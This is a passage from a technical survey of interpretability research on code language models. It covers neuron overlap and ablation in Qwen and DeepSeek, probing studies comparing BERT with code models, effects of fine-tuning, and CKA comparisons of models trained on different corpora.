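On average, the neuron overlap between the two languages is 1.94 times as large in DeepSeek as in Qwen. DeepSeek's three highest values are for constructs with the same keyword in both languages (`for`, `if` and `return`), while `def` and `fn` overlap least in both models. Subtracting the neurons that respond to bare keywords should remove some of this advantage, but perhaps not all of it. The study counts a pair as shared if its overlap exceeds 10%, but doesn't compare the overlap with chance. Larger sets of neurons overlap more by chance, so a difference in set size could also contribute to DeepSeek's higher values.

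In Qwen, nine concepts from Rust's type and trait system, including `Enum`, `Option`, `Iterator` and `Copy`, share many of their neurons at layer 14. Their average overlap, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, is 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups of nine. The nine concepts belong to several syntactic categories, so syntax alone doesn't explain the overlap. The study didn't detect this group in DeepSeek, and in Qwen the keywords for control flow and modules overlapped no more than expected by chance.

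### Do the neurons matter?

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Wilam set them to zero in one layer at a time, but only for Python in Qwen. If they are specific to a construct, removing them should reduce the probability of the correct token more in real constructs than in prompts with the bare keyword. The table gives the difference between the two changes in log-probability, where a negative number means that the real construct suffered more:

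| Construct | Layer | Neurons removed | Difference | Same number of random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `import` | 21 | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| `try` | 20 | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| `while` | 19 | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| `assert` | 18 | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| Function definition | 20 | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| `for` | 21 | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| `break` | 19 | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

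*What, Where, and How* counts the first four as clear successes, the next two as marginal and `break` as a failure. Even the largest effect, −0.054, is small, a drop in probability of about 5%. The random removals range from −0.066 to +0.066, so chance differences can be as large as any of the effects. Each result also comes from the layer where the effect was strongest, which biases the estimated size of the effect upward.

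The layers in the table, 18 to 21, fit Qwen's late peak. This is only modest support, because larger sets of neurons are easier to test and the sets are likely to be larger near the peak. DeepSeek's early peak has no causal test. Wilam considers removing neurons from a single layer unsuitable for DeepSeek, because its circuits build up gradually.

The study also trained probes to distinguish 24 constructs from their bare keywords. The probes worked almost perfectly at all 28 layers of Qwen, so they don't show that a construct becomes readable at a particular depth. They worked even for constructs with hardly any neurons above the threshold, because they can combine many weak signals. For each of the 276 pairs of constructs, Wilam compared the similarity of the two probe directions with the overlap between the two sets of neurons. The correlation peaked at 0.645, at layer 20, so the two methods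 partly agree on which constructs are related.

### Could the threshold create the gap?

The evidence for the depth gap uses a single threshold, 0.5, in every layer of both models. Wilam also tried 0.001, where practically all neurons are active, and 0.1, where almost none are specific to a construct. The gap has not been shown to hold at another threshold.

A fixed threshold can classify the same response pattern differently if typical activations differ in size between layers or models. Suppose a neuron has a value of 0.6 on loops and 0.4 on the bare keyword. At a threshold of 0.5, it counts as specific to loops. If both values double to 1.2 and 0.8, it counts as shared. If they halve to 0.3 and 0.2, it counts as inactive. The response to loops is 1.5 times the response to the keyword in all three cases, so the classification changes only because of scale.

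Circuit size seems to affect the concept fraction. In Qwen's late layers, the circuits of the six single-statement constructs contain nearly every neuron. Once both the construct and the keyword activate almost every neuron, the concept fraction has to fall, so its peak depends partly on where this saturation begins. In DeepSeek, the circuits of the same six constructs are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12, but the fraction peaks at layers 6 to 7. For these constructs at least, a high fraction at the peak can come from only a few neurons.

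Each model processes Python and Rust in similar layers, which Wilam treats as evidence that depth is a property of the model. But a fixed threshold would also produce this pattern if activations in a given layer have a typical size regardless of the language.

The gap may still be real. Differences in scale could move either peak earlier or later, and there is no obvious reason they would make DeepSeek's come first. A simple test would be to select the same share of neurons in every layer, such as the most active 5%, and see whether the gap remains.

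*Calibrated concept profiles* partly addresses this. Wilam measured how much each of OpenCoder's 147,456 MLP neurons varies on ordinary code and expressed its response to a construct in units of that variation. The neurons in this study are hidden units inside the MLP rather than values in its output, and their responses are measured at the construct's first token rather than the prompt's last. The 5% of neurons with the largest responses across the whole model count as the construct's carriers, so no layer has to contribute a fixed number.

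With this method, it looks doubtful that each construct has a single depth. The carriers for `for` loops are spread over all 24 layers. When Wilam looked for the layer with the largest response, leaving out the last layer changed the answer for 41% of constructs. An average over layers isn't very informative either, because it was about 10.9 for `for` loops both in the trained model and with random weights. Wilam now compares all neurons together instead of layer by layer.

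Removing carriers from the whole model had a larger effect than removing them from single layers in Qwen, although the models and tests differ, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. The whole-model test covered 16 constructs whose grammar largely determines a later token, such as the colon after a loop header. Removing the carriers raised the loss at those tokens by a median of 0.40 more than removing random neurons did, which is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct token by about a third. This is consistent with a construct depending on many layers.

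The new method also weakens the case for the cluster of six single-statement constructs. In OpenCoder, grouping constructs by shared carriers separated exception classes from built-in functions and picked out the comprehensions, but it didn't separate statements with a body from other constructs. The same keyword can have quite different carriers in different roles. The `for` of a loop and the `for` of a list comprehension share about a quarter of their carriers, compared with 5% expected by chance.

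### Why the gap can't be attributed to training data

Qwen and DeepSeek differ in training corpus, architecture, number of layers, starting weights and the course of training. With only one model of each kind, any of these could be responsible for the difference in depth. Comparing Python and Rust doesn't help identify the cause, since it changes the test input while the weights stay the same. It also can't separate the effect of Rust's design from that of the amount of Rust in each corpus.

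Isolating the effect of the corpus would require models that differ only in their training data. It would also require several training runs on the same data, to see how much the peak moves by chance.

Results from a single training run suggest that such chance variation could be large, at least for individual neurons. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed the carrier neurons of 169 constructs through OpenCoder's training on two trillion tokens. The loss on tokens largely determined by a construct's grammar mostly stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the carriers of all 169 constructs were still changing at the end. Only 14% of the carriers from the 4% mark were still carriers at the end, and removing the earlier set from the final model did not have a clearly larger effect than removing random neurons.

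A list of neurons therefore describes one checkpoint, not a model's permanent way of representing a construct. This matters less for the comparison of Qwen and DeepSeek, which uses fractions and layers, not individual neurons. But the comparison includes only one checkpoint of each model, so we don't know whether the two peaks are stable over training.

### Five measures, five depths

Other researchers have divided a model's layers into zones, typically with language-specific syntax at the bottom and shared concepts in the middle. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* studied Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, studied the same Llama model and Code Llama 7B. Because both papers include Llama-3.1-8B, it is possible to compare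 their measures without changing the model:

| Measure in Llama-3.1-8B | Where it is high | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for a token's node type | earliest layers, with a low at layer 9 | *Neuron-Guided Interpretation* |
| Similarity of the same function in two languages | layers 8–15 | *Neuron-Guided Interpretation* |
| Probability of keywords when decoding hidden states | rises from about layer 15 | Kargaran and colleagues |
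| How often a program's closest match is its own translation | rises almost to the end | Kargaran and colleagues |
| Number of neurons that favour one or a few languages | layers 0–4, then 18–22 | Kargaran and colleagues |

These results don't contradict each other, because each measure responds to something different.

A keyword such as `for` almost determines its node type, and word identity is easiest to read in early layers. The high node-type accuracy in those layers may therefore have little to do with parsing. Ma and colleagues instead labelled tokens by their parent node, so the same bracket could have many different labels. Their probes mostly improved with depth. Wilam's concept fraction goes further by subtracting the response to the bare keyword. A model can therefore have an early peak in node-type accuracy and a late peak in concept fraction.

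The two measures of translation also differ. The first is the average similarity between two versions of a function. The second is whether those versions are more similar to each other than to other programs. If all programs have similar representations in a layer, the average similarity is high, but the right translation is hard to find. In later layers, the average can fall while the right translation becomes easier to identify.

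Kargaran and colleagues measured keywords while models translated programs between seven languages. They converted hidden states into token scores after every layer, as Miller and colleagues did for closing brackets. In the first half of the layers, the probabilities of keywords and of the correct next token were close to zero. From about layer 15, the probabilities of English words and programming keywords rose first, and the correct token's probability overtook them later. When Code Llama translated a Java loop into Rust, its hidden states decoded to words such as `range` and `until` before the Rust symbol `..`, which has a similar meaning. The method only detects information in a form that the output step can use, so the model may still have information about syntax in early layers, where these probabilities are near zero.

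### Neurons for one programming language

The last measure in the table depends on how researchers decide that a neuron belongs to a language. Kargaran and colleagues recorded how often each neuron was active on 11 programming languages and English, and selected those active mainly on a few of these languages. Most of the selected neurons were in the bottom layers, but those selected for only one programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31, where the model prepares its output. In Llama 3.1, removing a language's neurons usually made the model worse at predicting text in that language. Removing them didn't work well for Java and C#, which resemble several other languages, or for most programming languages in Code Llama.

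*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* tried the same selection method on Llama 3.1 and found it unreliable. Removing the neurons selected for Python lowered the model's success at writing Python by 8% but at writing JavaScript by 36%. Kargaran and colleagues removed a different number of neurons and measured how well the model predicted existing code. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation* measured whether generated programs passed their tests, and a small change in predictions can have a large effect on a whole program.

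The study therefore proposed a score that also considers whether a neuron affects the loss:

$$\mathrm{PLS}(n, L) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_L}\left[\,|a_n(s)| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\right|\,\right]$$

Here $a_n(s)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on program $s$, $D_L$ is a set of programs in language $L$, and $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is the model's loss on the program. A neuron has a high score if it is strongly active and small changes to it would change the loss. It counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score for any other language and is among the highest overall. The table gives the share of problems that the models solved within three attempts:

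| Model and neurons removed | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, none | 46% | 41% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1, Python neurons | 8% | 9% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, as many random neurons | 38% | 37% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, Go neurons | 45% | 44% | 4% |
| Qwen 32B, none | 77% | 98% | 71% |
| Qwen 32B, Python neurons | 44% | 97% | 68% |
| Qwen 32B, as many random neurons | 55% | 82% | 52% |
| Qwen 32B, Go neurons | 71% | 92% | 4% |

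The Go neurons are very specific to Go in both models, and Llama 3.1 has only 315 of them. The results for the Python neurons are less clear. In Llama 3.1, removing them harms performance on JavaScript almost as much as on Python. In Qwen, removing them barely affects JavaScript, but it lowers Python performance only 11 points more than removing random neurons does. So the two models also differ in how they divide neurons between languages, though they differ in size, architecture and training data too.

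The same paper calls layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3.1 and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen "concept layers", because code with the same meaning has similar representations there while the node-type probe does badly. These layers start about a quarter of the way through Llama and about halfway through Qwen. Like Wilam's results, this suggests that a layer number, or even a relative depth, doesn't carry over from one model to another, although the method used to find these layers has its own weakness.

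### Similarity scores and pivot languages

The study of concept layers measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, without first subtracting the average vector. This can make unrelated programs look nearly identical. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because both have a large first number. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

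*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* found a serious problem with measuring similarity in code models. Even randomly paired programs had an average similarity of 0.74 to 0.97 across the layers of Code Llama 7B and 0.84 to 0.95 across those of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Program length also affected similarity. Rust solutions were about six times as long as Python solutions to the same set of problems, and in one layer of Qwen, the correlation between a language's average length and its similarity to English reached 0.96 in absolute value.

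High similarity in a middle layer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated programs are in the same layer. The middle layers may still hold shared concepts. In Code Llama, unrelated programs were least similar around the middle layers, so similarity scores were inflated least there, and the paper's own checks supported using a middle layer to compare languages. The exact boundaries of the concept layers are less certain.

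The paper mainly examines whether models have a pivot language, a programming language at the centre of their representations through which they relate the others. Kargaran and colleagues had found that C# aligned best with other languages overall and that Python aligned poorly, whereas studies of generated code had suggested that Python was the pivot. The new study subtracted the average vector and compared only programs of similar length, in three models and 11 languages. No language was consistently central. Python and Ruby were close to each other in all three models, but other groupings varied. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English descriptions of the problems, and Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest from them.

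In a second test, the researchers checked whether one language could serve as a bridge, or pivot, between two others. For each possible pivot, they used pairs of solutions to the same problem to learn a rotation from each language's vectors into the pivot's. They then mapped a program and 100 candidate programs in another language into the pivot's space and ranked the candidates by their similarity to the program. Ranking the correct solution first scores 1, second scores 1/2, and so on, so random guessing would average about 0.05.

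Between programming languages, every pivot averaged 0.19 to 0.22, and six of them, including PHP, C++ and JavaScript, were almost tied for the best average rank. When the query was an English description, Ruby (0.14) and Python (0.12) did best, so Python's special role may lie in connecting code with English rather than with other code. However, the researchers chose the pivot and learned the rotations themselves, so the test doesn't show that a model uses Ruby or Python as a pivot when it writes a program. They also compared languages mainly at a single middle layer, so the same languages might not do best at other depths.

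## Do models trained on code hold more code structure than models trained on text?

Models trained on code usually hold more code structure, but the advantage is often small. In the AST-Probe results described earlier, RoBERTa, which was trained on ordinary text, came fairly close to CodeBERT. Studies with more varied tasks found wide gaps for some properties and none for others. Nearly all of these studies compare released models that differ in much more than their training corpus, so they can't show how much of a gap comes from training on code.

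### A text model reads Java

Karmakar and Robbes included BERT in their 2021 study because it had learned from English books and Wikipedia and should have known almost nothing about code. They compared it with CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERTa, a smaller model with six layers instead of 12. Linear probes on each layer had to predict four properties of Java code:

- the length of a method, in five ranges
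- a token's node type in the syntax tree, out of 20
- the method's cyclomatic complexity, which counts independent paths through the code and grows with each `if` or loop
- whether the method contains a misspelled type, such as `flaot`

| Model | Length | Node type | Complexity | Misspelled type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| BERT | 76.1% | 89.9% | 42.7% | 86.9% |
| CodeBERT | 68.2% | 89.5% | 41.4% | 93.9% |
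| CodeBERTa | 70.4% | 92.6% | 40.8% | 90.1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.1% | 85.5% | 46.7% | 97.2% |

BERT beat CodeBERT on three of the four tasks. It trailed all the code models only on misspelled types, where a GraphCodeBERT probe with 100 training examples did better than a BERT probe with 10,000. The code models' accuracy varied from layer to layer, and no single layer was best for every task. BERT's accuracy was fairly even across layers.

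The node-type task was probably too easy to separate the models, because a probe can memorise the answer for each keyword. In a follow-up, the researchers prevented this by holding back some keywords. For example, the probe might learn to recognise primitive types from `int` and `double`, then have to classify `float`. On this version, BERT reached 54.0% and the code models 60.8% to 79.2%.

### Fifteen tasks and eight code models

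*INSPECT*, that follow-up by Karmakar and Robbes (2023), used 15 tasks with 10,000 balanced Java examples each. A fifth of the examples were for testing, so each score has a standard error of about one point, and gaps of one or two points mean little. In most tasks, the probe received one vector for the whole method, taken from a summary token. The researchers also removed tabs and line breaks, so a model had to infer indentation from the braces.

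The table gives accuracy in per cent at each model's best layer. The last column shows where the models together did best.

| Task | Guessing | BERT | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | Code models above BERT | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of keyword or symbol | 10 | 54.0 | 71.8 | 66.2 | 8 of 8 | first |
| Kind of identifier | 25 | 67.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 8 | middle |
| Length | 20 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 80.0 | 6 | early |
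| Misspelled type | 50 | 89.9 | 95.3 | 95.9 | 5 | early |
| Comparison turned into assignment | 50 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 80.8 | 6 | early-middle |
| Two neighbouring tokens swapped | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 69.4 | 7 | late |
| Wrong identifier | 50 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 6 | late |
| Random wrong keyword | 50 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 2 | middle |
| Similar wrong keyword | 50 | 61.5 | 62.7 | 61.9 | 3 | late |
| Number of different operators | 10 | 20.4 | 24.0 | 23.9 | 4 | middle |
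| Number of different variables | 10 | 22.5 | 31.1 | 33.7 | 5 | middle |
| Number of control structures | 10 | 31.8 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 3 | early-middle |
| Maximum indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 | 63.4 | 2 | middle |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 36.8 | 2 | early-middle |
| Number of execution paths | 10 | 29.0 | 32.3 | 35.4 | 6 | early-middle |

Code training helped most with recognising tokens and detecting when one is out of place, and much less with properties of a whole method. Only CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT beat BERT on indentation and cyclomatic complexity, and three code models did worse than BERT overall.

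The layer column does not show the large differences between models. CodeReviewer and CodeBERTa generally improved up to the last layer, and BERT improved up to the second-to-last. UniXcoder peaked at layers 2, 8 and 12.

### Why did BERT do so well?

Karmakar and Robbes think BERT compares well with the code models because those models represent structure poorly, not because BERT understands Java. The probes could often detect whether a method had any control structures, but not how many. The researchers suspect that transformers process code too much as a plain sequence and that most training objectives do little to correct this.

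Method length may also have helped BERT on the complexity task. Longer methods tend to be more complex, and BERT's vectors encode length well. Balancing the complexity classes doesn't remove this correlation. The researchers consider the effect limited because PLBART, a code model, did well on length and badly on complexity. PLBART's result shows that encoding length isn't enough to do well on complexity, but it could still have raised BERT's score.

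Another possible reason is a difference in how the models were trained to use the summary token. BERT's training includes using this token to predict whether one sentence follows another. CodeBERTa and JavaBERT were not trained on that task, so they may hold structure in their other tokens without collecting it in the summary token. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but results from a different set-up fit it.

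Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, found that BERT, which was trained on text, did worse than every code model on six of eight tasks, including predicting the depth of the syntax tree. These results come from averaging the vectors of all tokens when a task concerned a whole program, and using only the relevant tokens otherwise. The two exceptions had few examples, 200 for judging readability and 934 for telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and no model did much better on them than a simple word count.

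One of the six tasks tests variable scope. Troshin and Chirkova inserted a print statement for a variable either inside the block that declares it or after that block, where the name is no longer valid in Java. A probe on CodeT5 told the two cases apart 98.6% of the time, and one on PLBART 95.8%. Always answering that the variable is in scope would be right about 90% of the time, so the probes improved on that baseline by only about 9 and 6 percentage points.

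For most tasks, the best layers were between 4 and 10. Guessing a hidden variable name worked best at the last layer, probably because the task resembles the masked-token prediction the models were trained on.

Troshin and Chirkova also hid parts of the programs from PLBART and BERT. Masking keywords such as `for` made little difference, but masking punctuation brought PLBART down to about BERT's level or below. Much of what PLBART gained from code may therefore be the ability to use brackets, colons and semicolons. Masking punctuation also makes a program look very unusual, which could itself account for part of the drop.

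### Corpus or objective?

GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT were trained on the same corpus, so differences between them aren't evidence about the effect of training data. GraphCodeBERT did best on data-flow edges in Troshin and Chirkova's study and on counting variables in *INSPECT*, and both tasks are close to its extra training on data flow. The ranking of the two models on cyclomatic complexity also changed, from a 5.3-point lead for GraphCodeBERT in 2021 to a 2.7-point lead for CodeBERT in 2023.

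The other models differ in many ways at once:

- **Objective.** CodeT5 practises recognising identifiers, and UniXcoder trains on flattened syntax trees.
- **Size.** The eight code models in *INSPECT* have 84 to 223 million parameters and either six or 12 layers.
- **Languages.** JavaBERT learned from Java alone, while CodeBERT learned from six languages.
- **Kind of text.** CodeReviewer learned from changes to code and the comments of reviewers.
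- **Amount of training.** PLBART's original corpus had 680 million functions, about 80 times as many as CodeBERT's.
- **Tokenizer.** Each model splits the same program in its own way.

Two comparisons suggest that including code in the training data isn't enough for a model to hold more code structure than one trained on text. JavaBERT has BERT's architecture and was trained on Java with the same masked-token objective, yet it scored below BERT on 10 of the 15 tasks. PLBART scored below BERT on 12, despite its very large training corpus.

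CodeBERTa and CodeBERT, however, share a corpus and still differ widely. On maximum indentation, CodeBERT was 5 points ahead of BERT but 19 points ahead of CodeBERTa. CodeBERTa is smaller, which may explain part of the gap. CodeBERT was also trained to spot tokens that another model had swapped in, which is very similar to finding a wrong identifier.

Karmakar and Robbes conclude that the training objective is a key factor. That's plausible, but comparing these models can't confirm it. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would need to train the same model on the same code with different objectives.

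### What remains after training for one task

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower task. Troshin and Chirkova probed PLBART before and after fine-tuning it on five tasks, and also trained the same architecture from scratch on each task. Both versions learn from the same task data, so the gap between them measures what the original training contributed, though it doesn't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the training objective.

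The models trained from scratch usually did much worse, and sometimes did little better than simple baselines. Training only on a task such as finding bugs evidently teaches a model little about syntax or scope.

Fine-tuning also removed some of the information PLBART had. The losses were largest when the model was fine-tuned to detect duplicated code or predict defects, tasks where it only has to choose a label. Fine-tuning it to translate Python into Java caused almost no loss, and fine-tuning it to write code from a description or summarise code caused slightly more. Troshin and Chirkova suspect that models trained to choose labels rely on superficial cues. Translation needs a detailed representation of both programs.

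Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, looked at the layers of UniXcoder before and after fine-tuning it to find Python functions from descriptions. Their probe received a weighted mixture of all layers:

$$F = \sum_l \lambda_l H_l$$

Here $H_l$ contains the hidden states after layer $l$, and the weights $\lambda_l$ are positive and add up to one. The probe learns these weights, so a large weight suggests that its layer is useful for the property.

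| Property | Random vectors | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Layers with the largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token category | 76.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Whether a tree without its words fits a program | 64.7 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 4 to 7 |
| Finding programs that solve the same problem | 46.1 | 73.3 | 71.6 | no clear difference |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 34.8 | 89.8 | 62.2 | last |

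Only complexity became much harder to read. It also relied most on the last layer, and the top layers changed most in fine-tuning. To measure this change, Shi and colleagues calculated how similar 5,000 programs were to each other at each layer, before and after fine-tuning on five tasks. The two sets of similarities correlated above 0.8 in the bottom nine layers. In the top layer, the correlation was at most 0.5, except for code completion, which resembles UniXcoder's original training.

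Freezing layers also showed that the lower layers already contained what the search task needed from them. When Shi and colleagues froze the bottom nine layers, the average score for ranking the right function was 0.718, almost the same as the 0.720 with all layers trainable. With 11 layers frozen, it fell to 0.694.

Scores depend heavily on the set-up. UniXcoder gets 89.8% on cyclomatic complexity in Shi and colleagues' set-up but only 28.1% in *INSPECT*, which used different languages, datasets and probe inputs. Even random vectors scored 34.8% in Shi and colleagues' set-up, more than UniXcoder's trained vectors did in *INSPECT*. The results also differ on which layers matter most, since complexity was generally easiest to read from the early-middle layers in *INSPECT*. The last layer may get a large weight only because it adds something to the mixture, even if earlier layers also hold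 the information.

### Three objectives, one model

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) sorted token vectors into 350 clusters per layer, then checked what the tokens in each cluster had in common. Unlike probing, this method doesn't require choosing in advance which properties to look for. A cluster counted as syntactic if at least 90% of its tokens had the same label in the syntax tree.

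They fine-tuned CodeBERT separately to predict node types, detect compile errors and recognise programming languages. All three tasks drew on the same large collection of programs, CodeNet, so this comparison varies the objective more than the source of the code. These are the results for the last layer:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Node types | Compile errors | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
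| Clusters with a shared syntactic label | 94% | 97% | 87% | 84% |
| Syntactic labels matched by some cluster | 50% | 76% | 35% | 13% |
| Clusters with a shared prefix | 33% | 35% | 37% | 12% |
| Clusters with a shared suffix | 31% | 34% | 34% | 9% |

Training on node types made the clusters match more syntactic labels, as one would expect, since node types are syntactic labels. Training on compile-error detection made them match fewer, even though many such errors are syntactic.

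The 13% for language recognition exaggerates the loss. For that task, Sharma and colleagues used labels from six languages, which raised the total number of labels from about 72 to about 165. The clusters matched 36 labels before fine-tuning and 21 after, so the share would have been about 29% with the original total. The fall in shared prefixes and suffixes doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the fine-tuned model groups tokens less by spelling.

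Clusters based on spelling were most common in the lower layers. Some survived in deeper layers, but often inside syntactic groups, such as variable names with the same ending. Clusters matched syntactic labels most often in the early and middle layers, after which the matches levelled off or declined. Sharma and colleagues interpret the deeper layers as grouping tokens more by function. For example, one cluster contained `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. The evidence for this last trend is weaker because a language model assigned most of the functional labels.

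UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a newer left-to-right model, showed a similar decline in syntactic matches, though UniXcoder's was sharper. But the method leaves out the most frequent tokens, including `int`, `{` and `;`. Punctuation mattered most in Troshin and Chirkova's masking test, so the clusters may miss much of the models' syntax.

### Current models and their code-trained successors

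Comparing a general model with a code model trained from its weights removes some of the differences that complicate the BERT studies. Llama 2 and Code Llama have almost the same architecture, as do Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Layer-by-layer tests of syntax in these pairs are hard to find, but Chen and colleagues compared how Qwen models of the same size work out a program's answer.

The code models reached a usable answer and kept it until the output more often than the general models did. The improvement was largest for loops and nested function calls, and smaller for conditions and for passing a value along unchanged. Both kinds of failure described earlier still occurred. The delay between a readable and a usable answer also remained, averaging between 24% and 42% of a model's depth across the 16 code and general models. Code training therefore seems to help models produce usable answers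 more often without removing this delay.

Chen and colleagues also tested the models on 200 problems from CRUXEval-O, a benchmark that asks for a program's output:

| Size and family | General model | Code model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 33.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 49.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 17.5% | 36.5% |

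With so few problems, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The smallest code model failed mostly because it copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of answering. Llama 2 may have gained much more because the original model had learned so little code, whereas Qwen2.5 was already far better at this task.

*CodeSCM* (Gupta, Bhatt and Jana, 2025) compared the vectors that Llama 2 13B and Code Llama 13B produce for programming problems and their solutions. In a three-dimensional projection, problems and solutions formed nearly separate clusters in Llama 2 but lay closer together in Code Llama. This suggests that code training links descriptions to programs, but it doesn't show that Code Llama represents more syntax. The projection also discards most of each vector, and the study doesn't report results by layer. More specific evidence comes from the closing-bracket study described earlier,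 which found a reliable attention head in layer 30 of Code Llama 7B and none as reliable in Llama 2.

Gupta and colleagues argue that such a pair isolates the effect of training on code and text together. However, the successor was also trained on infilling and trained for longer, on another 500 billion tokens according to *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (2025). A fairer control would be Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of ordinary text with the same infilling task.

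## What changes when only the training corpus changes?

*On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* (2022) left the effects of training on code to future research comparing models that match in size and amount of training but differ in their data. Several groups have since trained such models and found that the corpus changes how a model arranges its inputs, what it can do and how quickly some attention heads form. There is still little direct evidence on how the corpus affects a model's representation of brackets, syntax trees or types.

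### Five corpora, one recipe

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 models of the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state. There are five models for each of five corpora:

- TinyStories, a collection of 2.1 million short English stories
- 165,440 Python files
- 2.8 million C functions
- the same functions in x86-64 assembly, a readable list of processor instructions
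- the same functions in machine code, written as pairs of hexadecimal digits

The five models trained on each corpus differ mainly in their random seed, so comparing them shows how much results vary by chance. The comparison of Qwen and DeepSeek had no such measure. All 25 models use the same tokenizer, which Parra trained on equal samples of the five corpora, and each model was trained on at most 500 million tokens.

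The C, assembly and machine code corpora are useful together because they contain the same functions in three forms, whereas Python and C files differ in what the programs do as well as in syntax. For example, the instruction `pushq %rbp` in the assembly for a function called `timespec_get` appears as `55` in the machine code. C has braces, declared types and named variables. In assembly, loops become jumps and most local variables become memory locations, but function names remain until the code is converted to machine code.

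To test whether code models predict brain activity during reading, Parra used 243 English sentences from a brain-imaging study. Each model processed every sentence after the earlier ones on the same topic, and Parra recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer. Parra also tested two untrained models with random weights as a reference.

### Comparing two models' hidden states

The 12th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 12th number in another's, so comparing the vectors directly would be meaningless. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how two models arrange the same inputs:

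$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' hidden states, with one row per sentence and each column's average subtracted. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of hidden states differ only by rotation and scale.

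Suppose each hidden state is a single number. For three sentences, one model has the values −1, 0 and 1, and another has −1, −1 and 2. The numerator is $(1+0+2)^2 = 9$ and the denominator is $2\cdot 6 = 12$, so CKA is 0.75. Doubling the second model's values wouldn't change the CKA.

The participation ratio estimates how many directions a model uses to spread out its inputs:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

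Here $\lambda_i$ is the $i$th eigenvalue of the hidden states' covariance matrix, which is their variance along their $i$th main direction. With eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is $6^2/(16+1+1) = 2$. The states vary in three directions, but one dominates, so they have two effective dimensions. With eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 2, the ratio would be 3.

### How much do the corpora matter?

The table gives the average CKA between models trained on the same corpus over the last eight layers, and the effective dimensions at three points:

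| Training corpus | CKA between seeds | Dimensions after first layer | Highest | After last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.90 | 1.7 | 26.0 | 23.9 |
| Machine code | 0.86 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| C | 0.81 | 1.8 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| Python | 0.71 | 3.6 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Assembly | 0.69 | 2.1 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| None (untrained) | 0.67 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 61.8 |

Models trained on different corpora are less alike than models that differ only in their seed. Python and C models have a CKA of 0.50, well below the agreement within either group, and Python and machine code models have a CKA of only 0.23. C and assembly models are the most similar pair of code models, at 0.62, as one would expect if the content of the programs matters as well as their form. But assembly models agree with each other only slightly more, at 0.69. Parra presents these comparisons as descriptive, without significance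 tests.

Differences between models trained on different corpora grow with depth. After the first layer, CKA is only 0.06 higher for models trained on the same corpus than for models trained on different ones. The gap is 0.12 after the third layer and 0.32 after the fifth, then barely changes. The small initial gap doesn't show that the early layers have learned the same things, because every trained model has fewer than four effective dimensions after the first layer. CKA there mostly reflects one or two dominant directions, which might encode something as simple as token position.

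CKA does not measure shared knowledge. The untrained models reach 0.67, presumably because they have the same architecture and receive the same tokens.

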